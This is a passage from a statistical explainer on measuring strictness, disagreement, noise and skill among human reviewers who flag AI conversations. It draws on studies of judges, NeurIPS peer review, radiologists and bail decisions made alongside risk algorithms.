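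The reviewers' small share of the variance shows that knowing the reviewer does little to help predict the verdict on a particular case. The gap between reviewers matters more to a user whose account is at stake, since the chance of losing it is 22% with one reviewer and 38% with another. The share will also fall if a team that scores severity in months or dollars starts receiving more varied cases, even if the gaps between reviewers stay the same.

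### Checking the estimate by splitting the cases

A split-half check tests the result without relying on the formula for sampling variance. The analyst randomly divides each reviewer's 100 cases into two sets of 50, calculates the flag rate for each set, and measures the correlation between the two rates across reviewers. Luck in one set is unrelated to luck in the other, so on average only real differences between reviewers can produce a correlation.

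For the twenty reviewers, the sampling variance with 50 cases is 0.21 / 50 = 0.0042. The expected correlation is therefore:

0.0043 / (0.0043 + 0.0042) = 0.51

If reviewers were identical, the expected correlation would be zero. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation between halves into a correlation for full sets of 100 cases. The result is 2 × 0.51 / (1 + 0.51), or about 0.67, the same as the weight used for shrinkage.

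With twenty reviewers, a single split of their cases can easily give a correlation of 0.1 or 0.8, even if the true figure is 0.51. Averaging the results of many splits removes the variation due to how the cases were divided, but not the uncertainty from having only twenty reviewers. If the queue assigns whole shifts, the analyst should keep each shift in one half. Otherwise a shift with unusually bad cases will raise the reviewer's rate in both halves and look like strictness.

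### Using a multilevel model

The variance correction is easy to do by hand when caseloads are equal and every case comes from the same pool. Real queues have unequal caseloads and several cells. A multilevel logistic model handles these together by estimating:

log-odds of a flag = average + reviewer's effect + effects of the cell and the case's features

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a flag. Using this scale keeps predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. The model assumes that the reviewers' effects follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its standard deviation, which measures how much reviewers differ. It also shrinks each reviewer's estimated effect automatically. For the twenty reviewers, the standard deviation would be about 0.31. If an average reviewer had a 30% chance of flagging a case, a reviewer one standard deviation stricter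 would have a 37% chance, and a reviewer one standard deviation more lenient would have a 24% chance.

GAO used this kind of model for its asylum estimates, with separate effects for the judge, the court, and the applicant's nationality and language. For applicants who had come forward on their own, the standard deviation between judges from May 2007 to September 2014 was 0.59, nearly twice the figure for the twenty reviewers.

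The spread between judges can shrink in log-odds while growing in percentage points. In the previous period, from September 2001 to April 2007, the standard deviation between judges was 0.78, so judges became more alike on the log-odds scale. But a representative applicant's chance with an average judge rose from 17% to 32%, and the same difference in log-odds produces a bigger gap in percentage points when the average is closer to 50%. The range covering the middle 95% of judges therefore widened from 44 points to 47. A company whose flag rate has changed should report the spread in both log-odds and percentage points.

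Researchers already fit similar models to human judgements about AI. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) models yes-or-no safety ratings with an effect for each rater and each item. It then adds the raters' culture and demographics to measure how much of the variance between raters these factors explain.

An item's effect is hard to separate from chance unless several people judge the same item. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which rated how well AI developers report their evaluations, therefore had two annotators rate some of the same items. For reports about sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators. But the 95% range for the annotator figure was 0.02 to 0.84, so the annotators could have differed very little or quite a lot.

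### Testing for drift

Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient as they gain experience, get tired or react to a recent mistake. To test for this, an analyst can compare each reviewer's first 50 cases with their last 50, after subtracting any change in the team's average.

Luck alone gives these changes a variance of 0.0042 + 0.0042 = 0.0084, or a standard deviation of about 9 points. A single reviewer's rate would have to move by about 18 points before the change stood out from luck. The team as a whole provides a more sensitive test. Suppose the twenty reviewers' changes have a standard deviation of 12 points. If nobody had really changed, luck would produce a figure this high only about 3% of the time. The same subtraction as before estimates the real changes:

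variance of true changes = 0.0144 − 0.0084 = 0.0060

The true changes would then have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The expected correlation between random halves of each reviewer's cases would still be 0.51, but between early and late halves it would be only 0.28. The spread between reviewers at any one time would be about 7.6 points, wider than the overall 6.6, because a reviewer who is strict in spring and lenient in autumn looks average over the year.

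The team's spread alone can't reveal this kind of drift. Anderson and colleagues point out that if a harsh judge and a lenient one swapped roles, the disparity between them would stay the same. They therefore estimated how closely judges' severity in one two-year period matched their severity in another, after accounting for luck. The correlations were between 0.70 and 0.75 in the early and mid-1980s, so judges were fairly consistent. After that, as mandatory minimum sentences and federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the estimates ranged from 0.68 to −0.24. Many of the later figures were too imprecise to interpret, partly because the judges had become more alike, which left less variation to correlate.

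Drift across the whole team is harder to detect. If the average flag rate falls from 30% to 24%, the reviewers may have become more lenient or the AI system may have become safer. Anderson and colleagues handled a similar problem by reweighting each judge's cases to match the mix of offences in 1986–87, but reweighting can adjust only for recorded differences. A company could get a more direct answer by mixing a random sample of last year's cases into this year's queue without telling the reviewers.

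## Estimating how many verdicts another reviewer would change

Flag rates show how strict reviewers are, but not whether they flag the same cases. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations and each flags 50. They may have flagged the same 50, or one may have flagged exactly the 50 that the other cleared. Their flag rates are equal either way, but in the second situation every verdict depends on which reviewer is assigned.

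The disagreement rate is the probability that two randomly chosen reviewers would give the same case different verdicts. Most queues send each case to only one reviewer, so the rate has to be estimated indirectly or measured with extra reviews.

### What flag rates reveal about disagreement

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how much the decision rates of judges reveal about their disagreement, and the same reasoning applies to reviewers. Let p and q be the flag rates of two reviewers with comparable cases, and let a be the share of cases that both would flag. The first reviewer alone would flag p − a, and the second alone would flag q − a, so:

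disagreement = (p − a) + (q − a) = p + q − 2a

We can't observe a, but we know its limits. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two flag rates. At that limit the stricter reviewer flags everything the other flags and some more, and disagreement is just the gap between the rates. At the other extreme, the reviewers overlap as little as possible. If p + q is below 100%, they may have no flagged case in common, and disagreement is p + q. If p + q is above 100%, they must share at least p + q − 1, which brings the maximum down to 2 − p − q. Therefore:

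|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

If one reviewer flags 20% of cases and another flags 35% of the same cases, they disagree on between 15% and 55% of them. If each flags half, the range is 0% to 100%, so their flag rates don't narrow down how often they disagree.

The justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the same cases, so their votes show how often two of them actually disagree. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. The actual figure was 41%, which is fairly close to the minimum because Thomas cast a liberal vote against a conservative one from Ginsburg in only 4% of cases.

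Disagreement won't always be so close to the minimum. Fischman expects it to be higher when the cases cover many kinds of issues or when the clear cases have already been resolved. In civil courts, for example, the parties often settle disputes with an obvious winner before trial. An automatic filter that clears harmless conversations and blocks plainly dangerous ones has a similar effect, since it leaves reviewers with the cases they are most likely to disagree about.

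For a whole team, we average the disagreement rate over all pairs of reviewers. Take the twenty reviewers from the previous section, who flag 30% of cases on average with a reviewer spread of 6.6 points. If their strictness follows a bell curve, the flag rates of two reviewers differ by about 7 points on average, so the disagreement rate is at least 7%. It could be as high as 44% if exactly six of the twenty would flag any given case. Collecting more cases would not narrow this range if each case still gets only one verdict. Using the recorded flag rates without first removing the variation due to chance would raise the minimum to 9%.

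Comparing reviewers' flag rates within each kind of case sometimes gives a higher minimum for how often they disagree. Suppose half the conversations are about self-harm and half are about hacking. One reviewer flags 80% of the self-harm conversations and 20% of the hacking ones, while the other does the reverse. Both flag half of their cases overall, so the overall rates give a minimum of zero. The rates within each kind show that the reviewers must disagree on at least 60% of cases.

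Fischman applied the bounds to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on at least 28.8% of the claims and at most 51.7%. Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as losses, because applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a strict judge. Excluding those claims would have made the strict judges look more generous than they were.

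The minimum is useful here because it means the choice of judge decided more than a quarter of the claims. The range is much less useful for judging a reform. If new training moved the range from 29–52% to 25–50%, disagreement might have fallen by half, or it might have risen.

### Learning from a second stage

Some institutions send a case to a second person only if the first lets it through. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied an example at Canada's Federal Court, where people can appeal if the government refuses them refugee status. One judge reads the file and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case gets a full hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigns judges at both stages without looking at the case's contents, and judges at the hearing rarely check who let it through.

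Hearing outcomes can be used to detect disagreement that doesn't show up in approval rates. Suppose judges A and B each let through 14 of every 100 comparable claimants, so their approval rates alone are consistent with no disagreement. At the hearings, 10 of A's 14 succeed but only 5 of B's 14 do. A must have let through at least 5 winners whom B would have refused, and B must have let through at least 5 losers whom A would have refused. The two would therefore disagree on at least 10% of claimants.

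A later version of the study finds that judges would disagree on at least 17% of all appeals, although they approve only 14% on average. Older methods, which don't use the second stage, estimated about 7%. Disagreement can exceed the approval rate because two judges who each approve 14% could choose entirely different claimants, and would then disagree on 28%. Judges who approved 14% at random would disagree on 24%. If the true figure is 17%, about three in five successful appeals would have failed before another judge.

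The 2017 version had a lower figure of 13%, but this applied to pairs of judges with equal approval rates and relied on a more detailed statistical model of how judges make mistakes.

An AI company could use the same approach if its first-line reviewers send flagged cases to randomly assigned senior colleagues. The estimate would still be only a minimum, because the cases that first-line reviewers clear never reach a second person. There is a different method for courts that publish only a panel's joint decision, and *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* applies it to Swiss asylum appeals.

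### Double review

Double review replaces the bounds with an estimate. The company picks some cases at random, sends each to two randomly chosen reviewers who do not see each other's verdicts, and counts how often they disagree. Ideally, reviewers can't tell which cases are duplicates, because they may take more care when they know someone will compare their verdicts.

Suppose the twenty reviewers double-review 200 cases and disagree on 44. The disagreement rate is 44/200, or 22%. The 95% margin of error, using the same formula as for a flag rate, is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), or 5.7 points, so the true rate probably lies between 16% and 28%. Without the 200 extra verdicts, the range would be 7% to 44%, however much ordinary data was collected. The margin assumes that many different pairs of reviewers took part. If the same two people did all the double reviews, the result would describe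 only those two.

Each split consists of one flag and one clearance. At a 30% flag rate, about 120 of the 400 verdicts are flags, and in 44 of those cases the other reviewer cleared the conversation. If a conversation is flagged, there is therefore about a 37% chance (44/120) that another reviewer would have cleared it. If it is cleared, there is about a 16% chance (44/280) that another reviewer would have flagged it.

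Whether 22% is a lot depends on the flag rate, because reviewers who flag very few cases will rarely disagree even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes this into account by comparing the observed disagreement with what chance would produce. Two reviewers who each flagged 30% of cases at random would disagree on 2 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 42%, so:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement = 1 − 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.48

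A kappa of 1 means that the reviewers always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance. The result of 0.48 is lower than some published figures for AI safety. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, annotators with backgrounds in AI safety reached an average kappa of 0.85 on one group of tasks and 0.74 on another. The average fell to 0.63 for malicious image editing, where the edited picture alone sometimes showed little sign of harmful intent.

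### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested its own decisions by having two separate committees review about a tenth of the submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference and ran the first experiment, which they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, without telling the committees that some papers had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat.

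| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa, from the two rows above | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

The slightly better 2021 rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, disagreement would be 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. The authors also knew about the experiment, and in 50 cases they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which may have skewed the results somewhat.

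These were verdicts by committees, each with several reviewers and a chair who weighed their opinions. Single reviewers would probably have disagreed more.

The two committees agreed much less about which papers deserved talks or other special attention. They chose 29 and 25 papers, and only 3 were on both lists. An AI company that asks reviewers to pick out the few most serious incidents of the month might find similarly little agreement.

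The conference also asked reviewers to flag papers that needed an ethics review, which is closer to AI oversight. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers received a flag from both. Because the great majority of papers received no flag from either set, the two sets agreed on about 96% of the duplicated papers, but kappa is only about 0.11.

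For the ethics flags, kappa is more informative than the 96% agreement rate. Someone who relied on that rate would not guess that 20 of the first side's 23 flags depended on who read the paper. However, *VABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical space, notes that kappa understates agreement when one verdict is rare, because the agreement expected by chance is so high. When flags are rare, it is safest to report how many cases both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many both cleared, so that readers can calculate any measure from those three numbers.

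### Three kinds of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide unwanted variation between people's judgements into parts with different causes. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains their terms with the example of doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. Level noise comes from lasting differences in strictness, such as one doctor always drawing larger outlines than another. Pattern noise comes from people reacting differently to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or time pressure. The parts add up when squared:

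system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each kind needs a different design:

| Kind of noise | An example among AI reviewers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One reviewer flags more of everything | Randomly assign cases and compare flag rates |
| Lasting pattern | One reviewer is strict about self-harm and lenient about hacking | Have several reviewers judge the same cases, each of them twice |
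| Occasion | A reviewer clears on Friday what they flagged on Monday | Give reviewers some of their own old cases again, unannounced |

Ordinary double review measures all three together. Cortes and Lawrence separated out level noise by fitting a statistical model to about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for the quality that reviewers saw in common, 0.24 for reviewers' general generosity or harshness, and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Level noise was therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27), or 16% of the total noise, and correcting every score for the reviewer's severity would have left the other 84%. They could not divide that remainder into lasting and passing parts, because each reviewer scored a paper only once.

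The squared formula suits scores but is misleading for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose one reviewer flags 15% of cases, and a second flags those cases plus another 15% of the total. They differ only in strictness, but the formula attributes 15% of the noise to level and 85% to pattern, because the stricter reviewer's extra flags all fall on marginal cases.

Disagreement rates are easier to work with for flags and clearances. Suppose the twenty reviewers unknowingly judge some of their old cases again and reverse 10% of their verdicts. Two reviewers with identical lasting tendencies would then still disagree on 10% of cases, so occasion noise accounts for 10 of the 22 points of disagreement between reviewers. The other 12 come from lasting differences. Strictness can explain at most about 7 of those, since that is the average gap between two reviewers' flag rates, so at least about 5 must come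 from lasting personal patterns.

Retests suggest that occasion noise can be large. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored some pictures again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. Roughly, 0.33 of the variation wasn't shared between annotators, and 0.21 wasn't shared between one annotator's two attempts, so nearly two-thirds of the noise would remain if one person did all the scoring.

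If the gap between attempts is long, reviewers may change their standards in the meantime. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Both had probably changed how they understood the task, since passing moods would not make them agree more with each other than with their earlier selves. The retest therefore measured a shared change as well as occasion noise. A short gap avoids this, but reviewers may then remember their earlier answers. Retests also take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make annotators careless.

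Norris looked for lasting patterns without a retest. If some judges shared an outlook, such as giving more weight to procedural mistakes, certain pairs would approve the same claimants unusually often. Norris found no clear sign of this and concluded that the disagreement came mostly from judges misreading the strength of cases. The test can't rule out lasting differences, because it would miss a pattern unique to one judge.

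Reviewers may also disagree because they notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the 2021 NeurIPS reviews into separate points. Only 34% of the points that one committee's reviewers made came up in the other committee's reviews. A single reviewer raised about 6% of the issues that a large enough group would eventually have found. By the model's assessment, the papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against them. Some of those criticisms may have been fair at the time, because the model was given the final versions, which authors could have corrected.

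### When both verdicts are reasonable

A refuted criticism is a mistake, but reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose a company's policy bans credible threats and allows violent fiction, and a user writes a story about attacking a school that has the same name as a real one. If the policy doesn't settle the case, one reviewer could reasonably flag the conversation and another could clear it. Fischman calls such cases indeterminate, meaning the rules don't require one particular result.

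After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the chairs showed the people in charge of the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed what the other committee had written, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection as the same verdict, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

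Reviewers can also report, as they work, that a case has more than one reasonable verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose that people who rate AI outputs mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. A rater who would accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" can then mark both. If the form allows only one answer, two raters who see the case the same way may record opposite verdicts.

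Flag rates alone can't show how many cases are indeterminate or how many verdicts are wrong, but they rule out some combinations of the two. Fischman gives the example of seven judges with decision rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. Suppose these are the flag rates of seven reviewers with equal numbers of comparable cases, and every case has one right answer. If 30% of cases deserve a flag, the reviewer who flags 10% must wrongly pass at least 20% of their cases, and the one who flags 60% must wrongly flag at least 30%. Averaged over the seven, at least 12.9% of verdicts are wrong. If some other share of cases deserved a flag, this minimum would be at least as high, because 30% is the median of the seven rates.

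Now suppose 20% of cases are indeterminate. A reviewer who never makes a mistake could then have any flag rate within a band 20 points wide, for example from 20% to 40%. Only reviewers outside the band must be making errors, so the minimum falls to 5.7%. For nobody to be wrong, the band must stretch from 10% to 60%, which would require at least half the cases to be indeterminate.

If all the New York asylum claims had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the claims had no single right answer, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84% of the claims had no single right answer. The true error rates could be much higher than these minimums. Anyone who thinks that asylum law usually gives an answer therefore has to accept that the judges made many mistakes.

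Double review gives a company more information, because experts can read the cases on which reviewers split. Suppose they decide that both verdicts were reasonable in 20 of the 44 split cases and that one reviewer was wrong in the other 24. Then at least 24 of the 400 verdicts, or 6%, were errors. There are probably more than 20 indeterminate cases, since two reviewers will sometimes happen to agree on one. If each reviewer's verdict on such a case is like a coin flip, the reviewers will agree on about half of them, so about 40 of the 200 cases would be indeterminate.

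Disagreement can be unfair even when the policy doesn't settle a case. Two users who wrote equally ambiguous stories may reasonably expect the same treatment, but one could lose an account because of which reviewer was on duty. Retraining either reviewer would make little sense, since neither broke a rule. The company would have to make the policy more specific or decide how to handle cases on which reviewers could reasonably disagree.

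The experts should also read a sample of the cases on which both reviewers agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 papers were accepted, they found no correlation between the reviewers' scores and how often those papers had been cited.

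## Telling a strict reviewer from a skilled one

A reviewer's flag rate depends on both skill and threshold. Skill is how well the reviewer separates real problems from harmless cases, and the threshold is how strong the signs of a problem must be before the reviewer flags a case. A high flag rate may come from a low threshold, or from poor skill that leads the reviewer to flag many harmless cases, so the rate alone doesn't show how skilled the reviewer is. Agreement between reviewers doesn't show this either, because two reviewers who always agree may both be wrong. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people pick out a signal from noise, gives separate measures of skill and threshold.

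### Measuring skill and threshold

Suppose three reviewers judge the same 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are real problems and 800 are harmless.

| Reviewer | Problems caught | False flags | Flag rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 80 | 24% | 80% | 10% | 88% |
| B | 120 | 120 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| C | 180 | 160 | 34% | 90% | 20% | 82% |

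The hit rate is the share of the 200 real problems that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 800 harmless cases that the reviewer flags.

Reviewers A and B would look equally strict in a leniency study, but B catches 40 fewer problems than A and wrongly flags 40 more harmless conversations. B gets no more verdicts right than a reviewer who clears every conversation.

Comparing A with C is harder, because C catches more problems but also flags more harmless cases. Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Impressions of harmless cases follow one bell curve, and impressions of real problems follow another with the same width but a higher average. The reviewer flags every case that seems more dangerous than their threshold. Skill, called d-prime, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

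Reviewer A flags 10% of harmless cases, so A's threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the harmless average, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. A also flags 80% of real problems, so the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations below their average. The two averages are therefore 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12, standard deviations apart. In general:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

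Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. For the three reviewers:

- A: 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- B: 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29
- C: 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

A and C are equally skilled, and C simply has a lower threshold. The usual measure of the threshold is the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero is halfway between the two averages, and a reviewer with a higher criterion needs stronger signs of a problem. The criterion is 0.22 for A, 0.39 for B and −0.22 for C.

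These results assume the two bell curves have the same width, and one hit rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to test that assumption. If real problems vary more than harmless cases do, A and C may not be equally skilled.

A gets more verdicts right than C, but this doesn't make A's threshold better. C misses 20 fewer problems and makes 80 more false flags, so C's threshold is better if missing a problem is more than four times as bad as a false flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold. If we count only the costs of mistakes, it becomes:

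best ratio = (harmless cases / real problems) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

The ratio is how likely a real problem is to give an impression of that strength, divided by how likely a harmless case is to give one. If a miss is six times as bad as a false flag, the best ratio is 800/200 × 1/6, or about 0.67. C's threshold has a ratio of 0.63, which is close to the best, while A's ratio of 1.6 is too high.

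The best threshold also depends on what the reviewer already knows. If an automatic filter has marked a conversation as suspicious, the conversation is more likely to be a real problem, so the reviewer should need less additional evidence to flag it, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains.

### The missing-outcome problem

To calculate d-prime, a company has to know which cases were real problems. If a reviewer clears a conversation and the user then attacks someone, the company may learn of the mistake. But if the reviewer closes the account, nobody finds out what the user would have done with it.

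Suppose the company eventually learns about all 40 problems that A missed, but not how many of A's 240 flags were right. Since none or all of those flags could be right, between 40 and 280 of the 1,000 conversations had real problems. B missed 80 problems and C missed 20, which raises the minimum to 80. A's hit rate could still be anything from 50% to 86%.

However, the company can tell that A is more skilled than B. Both flagged 240 conversations and B missed 40 more problems, so 40 more of B's flags must have been false. This comparison also works when reviewers judge different cases, as long as random assignment gives them nearly the same share of real problems.

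### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to pneumonia diagnoses in US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. Their final sample covered 4.7 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. X-rays usually go to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists working in the same place at similar times see similar patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. They couldn't count unnecessary diagnoses, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

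Radiologists' rates of diagnosing pneumonia ranged from 8.9% of patients at the 10th percentile to 12.3% at the 90th. Their miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. These figures exclude the third of X-rays that had almost no chance of showing pneumonia, such as those taken for a suspected broken rib.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases of it. If all radiologists were equally skilled, they should have missed fewer. The result also contradicts the common assumption in leniency studies that a stricter reviewer flags every case a more lenient one would flag.

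Chan and colleagues estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia, or 51 in every 1,000. At that rate, a radiologist who diagnosed pneumonia in 12% of all patients and missed it in 1.8% would find 33 of the 51 cases and wrongly diagnose 87 other patients. A radiologist who diagnosed it in 9% and missed it in 0.2% would find 49 cases and wrongly diagnose 41 others.

Differences between patients don't seem to explain the pattern. It was even stronger in the 44 of 104 local units where patients' ages didn't differ significantly between radiologists. Some misses could have gone unrecorded because patients went to a hospital outside the system, but the results were similar for veterans who relied heavily on the system.

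To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues used a model in which each radiologist forms an impression that is correlated with the patient's true condition. The correlation was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. If all radiologists had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. If they all weighed misses against unnecessary diagnoses in the same way, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less and the variation in miss rates would hardly change. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, such as its use of normal distributions, but the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more does not.

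Skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays. They also wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, so their skill may come partly from effort.

### Why a common threshold can do harm

Requiring all reviewers to flag the same share of cases can make verdicts worse if the reviewers differ in skill. A company may want to set such a requirement if it finds large differences in strictness.

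If a miss is again six times as bad as a false flag, C's flag rate of 34% is close to the best for someone with C's skill. B has more trouble recognising problems, so B should flag more cases to be safe, about 46% by the formula for the best threshold. At that rate, B would catch 166 problems and produce 296 false flags. If a manager made B match C's 34%, B would catch 145 problems and produce 195 false flags. B would make 101 fewer false flags but miss 21 more problems, and those extra misses are as bad as 126 false flags.

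Chan and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated a common threshold for radiologists, who on average treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Even the best common threshold led to worse results than letting radiologists choose their own, because the extra misses outweighed the drop in unnecessary diagnoses. Adjusting the threshold to each radiologist's skill produced only a small gain. Combining the impressions of two radiologists did much better, closing 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. The 35% is an upper limit, because the simulation assumed that the two never make the same mistake for the same reason.

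A common threshold does less harm, and can even help, when reviewers' priorities differ greatly from the organisation's. For example, if a reviewer is lenient because they think the policy is too harsh, moving their threshold corrects a real fault. The organisation therefore needs to measure skill before deciding what to do about a difference in strictness.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges in one large US city do much the same job as reviewers who check an AI system's recommendations. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and the judge makes the final decision. By law, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges detained 12% of the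 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

The researchers controlled for thresholds by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would therefore get the same results, even if the judge was more lenient. Any difference in misconduct among the released defendants must come from how well the judge and the algorithm rank defendants by risk.

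Judges had detained some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody knew how those defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all of those defendants would have misbehaved, to as high as 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

Random assignment gave the researchers a better way to estimate the missing outcomes. For example, three groups of reviewers with comparable cases might clear 70%, 80% and 90% of them, and 8%, 10% and 12% of the cleared cases might later lead to harm. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a clearance rate of 100%, which estimates the share of cases that would lead to harm if reviewers cleared everything. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines for all defendants and for those below various risk scores.

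An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the 95% range is wide, from about 41% to 97%.

The results depend on extending the lines correctly, but curved lines gave similar answers. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges weren't simply concentrating on preventing the worst crimes.

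The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%. To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers compared judges with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it had in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no significant difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

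The better judges made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker ones were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though such charges did predict misconduct well. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

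Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. An AI incident team might similarly start flagging harmless conversations after a missed threat makes the news.

The value of human oversight depends on both the reviewer and the system, so we can't conclude that 90% of people who oversee algorithms make them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which another risk tool's recommendations produced more errors than judges deciding alone. A company therefore has to measure the value of oversight for its own reviewers.

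### How advice and pressure shift a threshold

A reviewer's threshold can change with how a case appears on their screen. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A plain recommendation from the AI lowered people's criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Neither significantly changed d-prime or overall accuracy. Lowering reviewer A's criterion by 0.34 would raise A's flag rate from 24% to about 31%.

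People who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d-prime, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Hiring experts may therefore raise a team's skill without making its thresholds more consistent. Letting people explore the evidence without a recommendation didn't significantly change their thresholds, and it was the slowest design, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

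Recommendations also affect bail judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

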